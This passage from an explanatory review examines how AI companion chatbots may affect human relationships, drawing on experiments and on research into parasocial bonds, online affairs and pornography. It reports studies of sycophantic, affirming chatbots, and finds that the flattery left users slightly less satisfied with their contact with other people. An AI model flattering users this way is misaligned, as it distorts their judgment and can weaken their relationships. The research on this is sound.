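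People who used the affirming chatbot were less satisfied with their contact with other people than those who used the neutral one, averaging 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference was 0.20 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others. This pattern is what the displacement view's comparison argument predicts.

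The participants' other answers also suggest that they were comparing the chatbot with the people in their lives. Those with the neutral chatbot felt more understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the affirming chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points, and the narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. Participants with the affirming chatbot didn't feel significantly less understood by other people, so the gap seems to have narrowed mainly because they felt more understood by the AI.

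Ibrahim and colleagues also considered whether the explanation might be that a sycophantic chatbot turns users against the people they complain about. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with an affirming chatbot led participants to blame the other person no more than a conversation with a neutral one did. This result also strengthens the suspicion that criticism caused part of the effect in the *Science* experiments, although blaming someone else isn't quite the same as feeling in the right.

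A shorter experiment measured expectations more directly. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 592 people to name someone they would normally consult about a personal problem, then had them discuss the problem with an affirming or a neutral chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, those who talked to the affirming chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26). Both effects were stronger when the person was a friend or relative than a romantic partner.

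These findings are good evidence for a small effect of flattery, but not for an effect of chatbots in general. The researchers asked about satisfaction every week, but the group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys. The comparison therefore can't show whether the affirming chatbot lowered people's satisfaction or the neutral one raised it, relative to using no AI. The researchers also chose dilemmas in which flattery was likely to matter, such as whether to end a friendship.

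No one measured whether less satisfied participants became less patient or more demanding. They may have kept their disappointment to themselves. These chatbots started afresh each time, so the effect could be larger with a romantic companion that remembers everything its user says. It could also fade as the novelty wears off, but three weeks is too short to tell.

### Carrying habits over from chatbots to people

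The way people treat chatbots might also affect their relationships. In *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* (2024), Guingrich and Graziano argued that this effect depends on whether a chatbot seems conscious to its user, not whether it is. A chatbot that seems conscious activates the same mental model, or schema, that its user applies to people. In their later Replika experiment, they expected habits to carry over in this way.

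A man who thanks his Replika and asks about its day may become more considerate at home, while one who insults it whenever he is in a bad mood may become ruder. The theory doesn't require users to say that the chatbot is conscious. Guingrich and Graziano describe an experiment with 469 people in which many treated human-like machines as having beliefs and intentions, but whether they did so didn't correlate with whether they said the machines had minds.

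Much of the research they review is about how people respond to the machine itself, such as whether a robot's appearance affects how much people trust or help it. They call the findings on how people later treat each other "limited and sometimes indirect". Their own Replika experiment doesn't answer the question either, because its main result also appeared among people who had only played word games.

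*How Human is AI?* (2026) provides a more direct test. Participants first worked with ChatGPT, and some blamed it for doing badly while others praised it and encouraged it to feel proud. They then wrote an email to an imaginary subordinate who had skipped a required test before a product launch. Those who had blamed ChatGPT expressed more negative emotion in the email, averaging 2.21 compared with 1.38 for those who had praised it.

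That difference is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is surprisingly large. But only about 150 people took part, spread over four groups, so the true effect may well be smaller. The result also doesn't show that people had to see a mind in ChatGPT for the effect to occur. Blaming any faulty machine may put people in a bad mood, and they wrote the email soon afterwards. Because the delay was so short, the result doesn't show a lasting change in habits either.

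Seeing human qualities in AI may also change how people think about minds. *Large language models have divergent effects* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024) found that it enhanced people's perception of their own minds but made other people's minds seem less unique. Seeing others this way could make someone less considerate, but the finding is about people's beliefs rather than their behavior.

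The *Science* experiments offer some evidence against a large role for human-likeness. Cheng and colleagues made some replies warm and informal and others machine-like, but this did not significantly change how strongly people felt they were in the right or how much they wanted to repair the relationship. The content of the replies had a much larger effect. However, reading one reply is very different from talking to a companion every night for a year, and carry-over may depend on that kind of repetition.

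## What research on media figures, online affairs and pornography can tell us

Nobody has yet followed users of AI companions for ten years, but researchers have spent decades studying one-sided attachments to celebrities, online affairs and pornography watched in secret. Their findings apply to AI companions only where companions share the cause of the original effect. For example, if online affairs hurt a wife because her husband might leave her for the other woman, a chatbot should worry her much less, but if they hurt because he hid them, a hidden chatbot could hurt just as much.

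### Attachments to people on a screen

Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea of parasocial interaction in 1956, based on observations of radio and television personalities rather than experiments (AURA Lab, *Parasocial interaction*). Stein, Liebers and Faiss (2022), in *Feeling Better…but Also Less Lonely?*, describe it as a viewer's illusion of a two-way exchange with someone in the media. A parasocial relationship is an attachment that lasts after the programme ends. People form such attachments to newsreaders, athletes and characters in novels. These attachments sometimes feel like friendship or even love.

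Most of the evidence is against the idea that lonely people form more parasocial relationships. Derrick, Gabriel and Tippin (2008), in *Parasocial relationships and self-discrepancies*, noted that neither chronic loneliness nor low self-esteem reliably predicted parasocial interaction in earlier studies. Tukachinsky, Walter and Saucier (2020), in *Antecedents and Effects of Parasocial Relationships*, pooled four decades of research and found no significant link between a poor social life and parasocial relationships. They regard these attachments as an extension of people's social lives rather than a substitute for them.

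If companions worked in the same way, the selection view would be harder to defend. But Stein and colleagues report that the same meta-analysis found a fairly strong link (a correlation of 0.41) with people's immediate social needs. Someone with plenty of friends can still want company on a particular evening. PsyPost's *Longitudinal study shows how parasocial relationships changed over time* (2021) describes an example from the pandemic, a study that surveyed 166 people four times between April and June 2020. Those who distanced most strictly were especially prone to intense parasocial experiences, whether or not they had said they lacked friends.

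Folk and Dunn found a similar pattern when they compared the same chatbot users at different times. People turned to chatbots more after feeling more isolated than usual. The parasocial research therefore supports a modified selection view, in which companions attract people during lonely periods as well as people who are always lonely.

The link with lasting loneliness may also be stronger for newer kinds of media figure. *Adaptation of Parasocial Relationships in Social Media Scale* reports that lonelier people had stronger attachments to figures on social media, partly because they were less satisfied with their lives. *Physical activity and adolescents' parasocial relationships with virtual idols* found a similar link for virtual idols, computer-generated performers that are closer to AI companions than newsreaders are. These are correlations, so the attachments could also have contributed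 to the loneliness.

### Can a favourite programme replace company?

In *Social surrogacy* (2009), Jaye Derrick, Shira Gabriel and Kurt Hugenberg tested whether television programmes can give people a sense of belonging. In the first of the four studies described in University at Buffalo's *A Warm TV Can Drive Away Feelings of Loneliness and Rejection* (2009), 701 students reported that they turned to favourite programmes when they were lonely and felt less lonely while watching. The other three were experiments. Being reminded of a threat to a close relationship usually lowers people's mood and self-esteem, but in one experiment with 116 participants, thinking about a favourite programme protected against this. Thinking about a programme they didn't much care for did not.

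The researchers left open whether the programmes satisfied the need for company or only suppressed it, which is also the main uncertainty about the comfort AI companions provide.

Stein and colleagues got less encouraging results when they randomly assigned 151 German-speaking adults to write about a favourite media figure, write about a close friend or relative, or solve puzzles. Writing about a media figure improved mood about as much as writing about a friend or relative did, although its advantage over the puzzles was only just statistically significant. But loneliness, measured on a five-point scale, fell by 0.24 points after people wrote about a friend or relative, compared with 0.03 after they wrote about a media figure and 0.04 after they solved puzzles.

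The experiment doesn't show that television is useless against loneliness, because participants spent four minutes thinking about a character rather than watching one. Still, in experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, chatting with a companion for 15 minutes reduced loneliness about twice as much as watching YouTube did, so getting a reply seems to make a difference.

People may also turn to media figures to get away from the people they live with. *When Do Real-World Rejections Motivate People to Seek Out Symbolic Social Bonds* (Murray and colleagues, 2025) combined daily diaries from 2,794 people in the United States and Britain during the first six months of the pandemic. After a day when people they knew had hurt them, participants spent more time with favourite shows, books and celebrities, but only if they had also spent more time than usual with friends, family or a partner. The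 researchers' explanation is that people look for safer company when they can't avoid those who hurt them.

That would fit Marta, who starts chatting after quarrels with a husband asleep in the same flat. But the effect in the diaries was tiny. A rise in hurt from "not at all" to the top of the scale went with only about a tenth of a standard deviation more time with favourites. The effect may also have little to do with attachment. Murray and colleagues found no significant effect of hurt on time spent following the news, and took this as a sign that people wanted safety rather than distraction. But the estimate for news was about two-thirds as large as the one for favourites, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

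The diaries also provide a small test of displacement. Murray and colleagues checked whether time with favourite shows after a hurtful day affected how much time people spent with others the next day, and found no significant effect. Television, at least, doesn't seem to have kept them away from their families, though lockdowns gave many of them little choice about whom they spent time with.

### A media figure that replies

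Unlike a television character, a companion replies, remembers what the user has told it and adapts to the user. Grohol (2026) argues in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* that this may come closer to the feeling of mutual intimacy than any earlier medium. After a quarrel, for example, a companion can tell a wife that she was right, as well as distract her as a detective series might.

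Companions are also more private than media figures. Friends and relatives often share favourite shows and celebrities, as Murray and colleagues point out, so a series can give two sisters something to talk about. A user talks to a companion alone, and few people want to hear about those conversations in detail. The parasocial research therefore probably underestimates both how much comfort a companion can give and how much human contact it can replace.

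Social media influencers fall somewhere in between, since they answer some comments and broadcast live. *Parasocial Engagement With Social Media Influencers and Mental Health Outcomes* (Li, Liu and Liu, 2026) combined 17 studies of people's attachments to them. Stronger attachments went with higher well-being (a correlation of 0.42) but also with more addictive use of social media (0.33). The links were stronger for the feeling of interacting with an influencer than for a lasting attachment. If responsiveness strengthens both links, they should be stronger still for AI companions. However, 14 of the 17 studies surveyed people only once, so the link with well-being may arise because cheerful people are more inclined to feel that an influencer is a friend.

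People believe that one-sided attachments help them. In *People perceive parasocial relationships to be effective at fulfilling emotional needs* (2024), Lotun, Lamarche and colleagues found that participants rated their favourite YouTubers as better at meeting their emotional needs than acquaintances, but worse than the people closest to them. If the same holds for AI companions, they should threaten casual friendships before marriages.

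### Why online affairs hurt

Online affairs are a closer parallel for the partner of someone with a romantic AI companion, because both kinds of intimacy consist largely of text. *Pathways to online infidelity* (2023) counts romantic or sexual contact over the internet as infidelity if at least one partner sees it as an unacceptable breach of faithfulness.

In *Pushing the Wrong Buttons*, Monica Whitty (2003) asked 1,117 people aged 17 to 70 to rate how unfaithful various online and offline acts were. She analysed the ratings with factor analysis, which finds questions that people tend to answer alike. The answers formed three groups: sexual infidelity, emotional infidelity and pornography. Online acts did not form a separate group. Cybersex (describing sex to each other in messages, usually while masturbating) fell in the same group as sexual intercourse.

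Factor analysis shows that people who were strict about cybersex tended to be strict about intercourse too, not that they thought the two were equally bad. It also suggests that they judged an act by the kind of intimacy it involved and didn't treat acts done through a computer as a separate moral category.

For her next study, *The 'Realness' of Cyber-cheating*, Whitty (2005) gave 234 Australian students the opening of a story and asked them to finish it. In one version, Mark realises that his girlfriend Jennifer has developed a relationship with someone else over the internet. In the other, Jennifer discovers the same about Mark. In 84% of the stories the partner felt betrayed, but in only 51% did the person having the online relationship believe they had been unfaithful.

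Adding up the four groups of students in the published results shows which reasons they gave.

| Why it was infidelity | Stories | Why it wasn't | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody should have more than one relationship | 55 | They were just friends | 20 |
| Emotional infidelity | 27 | It was only flirting or fun | 19 |
| Sexual infidelity | 27 | It was a computer and not real | 17 |
| It was secret | 16 | They had never met and never would | 13 |
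| | | There was no physical sex | 9 |
| | | The other person was of the same sex | 3 |

Emotional infidelity came up exactly as often as sexual infidelity, mostly in stories by women. Confiding in someone else probably hurts a partner because couples tend to see themselves as each other's main confidant. Earlier researchers, whom Whitty cites, called this "mental exclusivity" and thought it might matter as much as sexual exclusivity. A man who tells someone else his fears has given that person part of his wife's role, even if they never have sex. An AI companion that hears about a husband's fears every night also threatens the couple's mental exclusivity.

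One student's character excused her online affair by calling the other man "just words on a screen", which was false of an online lover in 2005 but is nearly true of a chatbot. Most of the betrayed partners in the students' stories were unmoved by such excuses. The two characters' disagreement also fits Willoughby's account of users who hide their chats but don't regard them as cheating.

The stories show what students found believable, not how real couples react. The opening also steered students towards a story about cheating by stating that one partner had a relationship "with someone else". A researcher could replace those words with "with a chatbot" and give the task to similar students to measure how much it matters that the other party is human. The experiments on jealousy of AI rivals come close, but participants rated their feelings rather than deciding what the story was about.

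### Secrets and their discovery

Secrecy can damage a relationship even before a partner discovers the secret. Murray and colleagues describe earlier research in which people who thought their partner was hiding things kept more secrets themselves. Other couples in this position had more to argue about. A wife who notices that her husband now turns his phone face down may withdraw from him without ever learning about his AI companion. He may then complain to the companion that she has become distant.

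In *Effects of Cybersex Addiction on the Family* (2000), Jennifer Schneider surveyed 91 women and 3 men whose partners' online sexual activities had caused them serious problems. In about 61% of cases, those activities had never led to sex offline. The respondents still described feeling betrayed and humiliated, and many felt it was hopeless to compete with the people and pictures on the screen. Repeated lying was a major cause of their distress. About 22% had separated from their partners.

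The survey doesn't show how often couples separate over cybersex, because it included only people whom cybersex had already badly harmed. But it does show that a sexual relationship confined to a computer can cause this much pain, and two of the causes (the lies and the comparison) could apply unchanged to an AI companion.

Some reasons for objecting to online affairs don't apply to chatbots. Whitty suggests that people find cybersex more threatening than pornography because a partner is more likely to meet an online lover than a porn star. She also cites a study in which people judged a fantasy about a partner's best friend to be more unfaithful than one about a film star. By that reasoning, a chatbot should be the least threatening rival, because a partner can't meet it in person. But in YouGov's British survey, more people called romantic conversations with a chatbot cheating than said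 the same of fantasising about another person. The possibility of losing a partner to a rival evidently explains only some of the objection to online affairs.

The lack of a second person also changes how an affair ends. A human lover may get bored, demand a divorce or write to the wife. An AI companion has no life of its own that would lead it to make such demands, so nothing forces the user to choose, and the secret can last for years. The company that runs the companion can still change or end the relationship overnight. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) report in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* that after Replika temporarily removed erotic role-play in 2023, angry, sad and fearful posts on its Reddit forum increased for close to a month. A husband who had kept his companion secret would find it hard to explain such grief to his wife.

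### Pornography and couples

Most people judge pornography less harshly than cybersex, but researchers know more about how couples fare when a partner watches it. In *Pornography Consumption and Satisfaction* (2017), Paul Wright and colleagues combined the results of 50 studies, which had more than 50,000 participants in total. People who watched more pornography were somewhat less satisfied with their sex lives and relationships. When the researchers analyzed men and women separately, the link was statistically significant only for men.

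Some studies followed people for years. Samuel Perry's *Pornography Use and Marital Separation* (2018) used a survey of 445 married Americans in 2006 and 2012. Those who watched any pornography in 2006 were more than twice as likely to have separated by 2012, even after adjustment for their earlier happiness with their marriage and sex life. But the likelihood of separation fell again among those who watched most, which would be unexpected if pornography itself caused separations. The estimate is also imprecise because a sample of this size contains few separations.

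In *Till Porn Do Us Part?* (2018), Perry and Cyrus Schleifer examined 2,120 married Americans from a national survey. The probability of divorce was about 11% for people who started watching pornography between surveys and 6% for similar people who didn't. The link was strongest among those who had been happiest in their marriage at the start, which is some evidence against the idea that only unhappy people start watching. But Perry and Schleifer accept that a marriage may deteriorate between two surveys and lead someone to start watching pornography.

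Surveys of both partners suggest that pornography use and relationship quality affect each other. Linda Muusses and colleagues followed 190 newlywed Dutch couples for *Internet pornography and relationship quality* (2015). Husbands who watched more online pornography got on slightly worse with their wives a year later, and husbands who got on worse watched more a year later. Yet when husbands watched more, their wives' sexual satisfaction rose slightly. Willoughby, who later led the survey of young couples and AI companions, found in *Differences in Pornography Use Among Couples* (2016) that couples were less satisfied and less stable when one partner watched much more than the other. Those 1,755 couples answered only once, so unhappy couples may have been less likely to share the habit in the first place.

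Researchers still disagree about cause, partly because it is hard to separate the effects of pornography from those of behaviour that accompanies it, such as masturbation. In *Is the Link Between Pornography Use and Relational Happiness Really More About Masturbation?* (2020), Perry analysed two national surveys and found that people who watched more pornography were less happy in their relationships. Once he accounted for how often people masturbated, the link disappeared in one survey, and in the other, people who watched more pornography were happier. Pornography itself may not make people less happy. Or it may lead them to masturbate instead of having sex with their partner, in which case adjusting for masturbation removes part of the effect the analysis was supposed to measure.

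Experiments haven't settled whether pornography harms relationships. In one, reported in *A Love That Doesn't Last* (2012) by Nathaniel Lambert and colleagues, people who gave up pornography for three weeks ended up more committed to their partners than people who gave up a favourite food, but only 20 people took part. A well-known 1989 experiment found that men who had looked at *Playboy* centrefolds rated themselves as less in love with their wives or girlfriends. Rhonda Balzarini and colleagues repeated it three times with larger samples in 2017 and did not find the effect.

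That failure matters for the worry that users will compare their partners with a companion. Looking at a more attractive body doesn't seem to make men love their partners less, at least not straight away. But in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks of talking to an affirming chatbot made people slightly less satisfied with their contact with others. If comparison with a companion harms relationships, its attentive replies are more likely to be the cause than its looks.

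The pornography research predicts the lower stability that Willoughby's team found among heavy users of romantic companions, but not their higher satisfaction. These users also watched more pornography than other respondents, so the apparent link between companion use and lower stability may partly reflect the link already found with pornography.

Unlike pornography, a companion can also comfort its user after a bad day and offer advice about the marriage. Many people rely on their husband or wife for comfort, so a companion could take over more of a partner's role than pornography could.

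### Which parts of a relationship a chatbot can provide

All three comparisons treat a companion as a new version of something older, but Smith and colleagues, who study close relationships at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared chatbots directly with people. In their field, a relationship is close if two people influence each other strongly, in many kinds of activity, often and over a long time. Users can talk to a chatbot many times a day for years, about nearly anything, but talking is almost all they can do together. The influence is also lopsided, because a chatbot can change how its user lives, while the user's effect on the chatbot is mostly limited to what it writes next.

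Close relationships help people feel connected. This feeling arises when someone reveals something personal and the response makes them feel understood and cared for. Chatbots can produce such responses. In one survey, 101 Replika users reported feeling closer to their Replika than to a close friend, and of the relationships compared, they felt closer only to a close relative. These users had stayed with the app, so the survey shows that such closeness is possible but not how common it is.

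An AI companion still doesn't give you the sense that it has chosen you. It is available to anyone who downloads it, whereas a person who seeks you out could have spent the evening with somebody else. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which students talked for 20 minutes to a person face to face, to a person online or to Replika. The conversations with Replika had the most positive tone, but the students liked the human partners more.

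Close relationships also provide support. Chatbots are good at sympathy and often at advice, but they can't drive anyone to hospital or hold their hand. They also don't need help, so their users miss the benefits of giving it, which in human relationships include better health. Close relationships also help people grow by exposing them to someone else's interests and opinions. A chatbot can let a shy person try out a new identity in private, but one that adapts to its user offers few surprises. In a two-week study of new Replika users, average daily use fell from 20 minutes on the first day to about 10 from the third day on.

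Some of these limits are temporary. In 2025, Smith and colleagues listed poor memory as a major weakness, but Grohol describes current systems as able to remember users between conversations. Better memory would make a companion less repetitive and harder to give up, but the companion would still have no needs of its own, so users would get no practice at compromise or sacrifice.

This analysis suggests that companions should first displace contact with friends and relatives whom users mostly talk to, and only later, if ever, contact with those they depend on for practical help. A chatbot offers Marta much the same thing as a sister in another city whom she mostly phones, but it can't replace a brother who looks after the children on Fridays. Spouses usually provide both conversation and practical help, so a couple could stop having conversations while the rest of their marriage carries on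 as before. Researchers could test this by asking users separately about talking to people, doing things with them and getting help from them, instead of asking only how much time they spend together.

| Older research | What companions share with it | What is different about companions | Prediction that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachments to media figures | A strong feeling of closeness to someone who is always available and can't reject the user | They reply, remember and adapt, and friends seldom share them | People will turn to companions at lonely or hurtful times and feel better for a while, even if they have friends |
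| Online affairs | Flirting, confiding, secrecy and an unfavourable comparison for the partner | No second person can want the user, leave or break up the couple | Partners will often feel betrayed when the user doesn't think anything wrong has happened, and hiding it will make the hurt worse |
| Pornography | Private sexual use, often by only one partner | They also offer conversation, comfort and advice | Couples in which only one partner is a heavy user will tend to be less stable, without this showing that the companion is the cause |
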